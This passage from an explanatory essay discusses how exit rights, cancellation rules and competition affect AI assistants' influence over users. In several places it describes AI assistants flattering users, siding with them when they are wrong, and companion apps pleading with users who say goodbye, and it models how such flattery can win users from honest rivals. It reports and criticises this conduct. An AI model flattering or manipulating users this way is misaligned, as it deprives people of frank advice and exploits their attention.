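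Meta has a point about the fee, but the order protects a valuable option for users, who can escape the assistant's influence by replacing it without losing their contacts. This is close to what Thaler and Sunstein require of a nudge. The order also lets people try a rival in an app they already use, and the search experiment suggests that trying a rival matters more than a settings menu.

### Cancelling, and taking your friends with you

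Some companies deliberately make it hard to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of making Prime subscribers go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle that and related claims. The FTC had also written a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025, days before it was due to take full effect, because the agency had skipped a required step. The FTC started the process again in 2026. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers in the EU have had to provide a button that lets customers withdraw from a contract during the cooling-off period, usually 14 days.

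Rules that make subscriptions easy to cancel are worth having, since a difficult cancellation process benefits only the company that built it. But they address a small part of the problem for AI. Most people don't pay for their chatbot, so they have no subscription to cancel. For those who do pay, losing the chatbot's memories and their own routines may matter far more than the time it takes to cancel.

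The writer Cory Doctorow argues for a broader right to exit, under which people could leave a platform and keep in touch with those who stay. His model is Mastodon, a social network made up of many independent servers. People who fall out with the owner of one server can move to another and take their followers with them. In the earlier messaging app example, you would then gain 10 by moving and lose nothing, so your 50 friends wouldn't have to agree on a date to switch.

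Doctorow also thinks such a right would be easier to enforce than rules about behaviour. To decide whether a company did enough about harassment, a regulator has to define harassment, investigate what happened and judge what was reasonable. If a user complains that a company hasn't handed over their data, the regulator can just tell the company to send it again.

This serious advantage applies to AI too. A regulator could much more easily check whether an assistant's memory was transferred to a rival than whether the assistant flattered its user. The import prompts are already a mild form of what Doctorow recommends, because they let a newcomer connect its product to an established one without permission. A legal right would stop the established company from blocking the prompts.

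Congress has not created the right Doctorow describes, which would let users take their followers to another app. The ACCESS Act, which would make large communication services work with their competitors, was still in a Senate committee when Bursztyn and colleagues wrote in June 2026, and earlier versions had failed. Doctorow's right also would not free the students who wished that nobody on campus used TikTok, because they would still feel left out if they used no such app.

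### When competition makes influence worse

All these remedies assume that companies will treat users better if they have to compete for them. But companies may compete for users' attention, and the most effective way to hold it may be bad for users.

Suppose two assistants are equally capable and start with 1,000 users each, but one flatters its users. Every month, 10 per cent of the honest assistant's users move to the flattering one, and 5 per cent of the flattering assistant's users move back. The numbers settle at about 1,333 users for the flattering assistant and 667 for the honest one. If a transfer button doubles both rates, the numbers reach the same split sooner. The company behind the honest assistant also sees its users leaving and may copy its rival.

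The real numbers are unknown, but the direction is plausible. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, most people who could choose a response style chose the flattering one. Competition discourages influence that people find embarrassing or annoying, which is partly why OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model. But a company may respond to such episodes by making its flattery less obvious.

Less competition wouldn't obviously help, because a monopolist that sells advertising also profits from attention, and its users have nowhere else to go. Users who want frank advice are better off with ten assistants than with one, as long as they can tell which is frank. Independent testers could help by publishing how often each model sides with users who are in the wrong. Car buyers can't judge safety from a test drive, so carmakers could compete on it only once somebody else measured it with crash tests.

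Some people would read the test results and choose the flattering assistant anyway. A rule that applies to every company would help them, and those who never read the results, more than another competitor would. A companion app that stops pleading with people who say goodbye may lose users' time and revenue to its competitors unless the law makes them all stop. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly would restrict social media features that play on the fear of missing out, even if the market were competitive.
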